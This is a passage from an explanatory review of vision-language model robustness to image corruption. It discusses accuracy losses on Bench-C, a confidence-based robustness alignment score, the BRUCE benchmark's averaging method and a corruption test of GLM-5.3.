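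Thirteen other models answered between 35.2% and 66.7% of the clean questions correctly and lost 4.0 to 11.5 points under corruption. Qwen2.5-VL had the highest clean accuracy and the largest loss, but its average of 55.2% under corruption was far above the 40.1% of Falcon2-VLM, which lost the least. A model with a smaller loss therefore isn't necessarily the better choice, as with the relative score on ImageNet-C.

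Across all models and corruptions, 12.0% of answers went from right to wrong and 4.8% from wrong to right, for an average net loss of 7.2 points. Some of the corrections are probably lucky guesses, since a model that changes a wrong answer will sometimes land on the right one. Bench-C selects questions with unstable answers, which makes such changes more common, and Sui and colleagues accept that it doesn't measure how often failures occur in ordinary use.

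They also measured changes in confidence. Let *C* be the gap between a model's confidence in its answer and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Let *S* be the uncertainty of its probabilities over the options, scaled from 0 to 1. With Δ for the change under corruption and [*x*]₊ for the larger of *x* and 0, their robustness alignment score is

$$\mathrm{RAS}=-\Delta C-[\Delta C]_+[-\Delta S]_+-[\Delta S]_+[-\Delta C]_+$$

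The first penalty applies when a model becomes more certain but its confidence fits the outcome less well, and the second when the fit improves but the model becomes less certain. If a model gives the right answer with 90% confidence on the clean image and 60% on the corrupted one, *C* rises from 0.1 to 0.4. The model's uncertainty also rises, so both penalties are zero and the score is −0.3, although accuracy hasn't changed.

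Answers that stayed right lost little support, with an average score of −0.019, while answers that went from right to wrong averaged −0.709. Most of the damage the score measures therefore already shows up in accuracy. The score is still useful for a system that passes uncertain cases to a person, which depends on the model's confidence as well as its answers.

### Tests of newer models

Commercial models often don't provide confidence scores, which makes them harder to compare. *BRUCE* (Rehman and Shafique, 2026) tested open-source and API-based models (which run on a company's servers) on chemistry and mathematics questions with blurred, low-contrast, cropped or rotated pictures. High accuracy on clean pictures did not reliably predict robustness.

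Their main score averages four kinds of deterioration: lost accuracy, less reliable confidence, less varied answers and the severity of new errors. If a model gives no confidence values, they average the other three and maintain that all models remain comparable. But a model that scores 0.3 on those three and 0.1 on confidence would average 0.25. If the same model gave no confidence values, it would average 0.3, which counts as less robust. Plain accuracy for each corruption is a safer basis for comparing commercial models with open ones.

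*Fitting Vision Adapters at Frontier Scales* (2026) describes a test of GLM-5.3, a leading open model, connected to a fixed image encoder through a small trained connector. The test uses MMMU-Pro questions, a comparison without pictures, and corruptions that include brightness increases of 10% to 50% and partial or complete loss of colour. The comparison without pictures is especially useful because models can answer many MMMU-Pro questions from the text alone. But brighter photographs and black-and-white ones are common on the web, so even a perfect result on these changes would not show how the model handles a distortion it has never seen.
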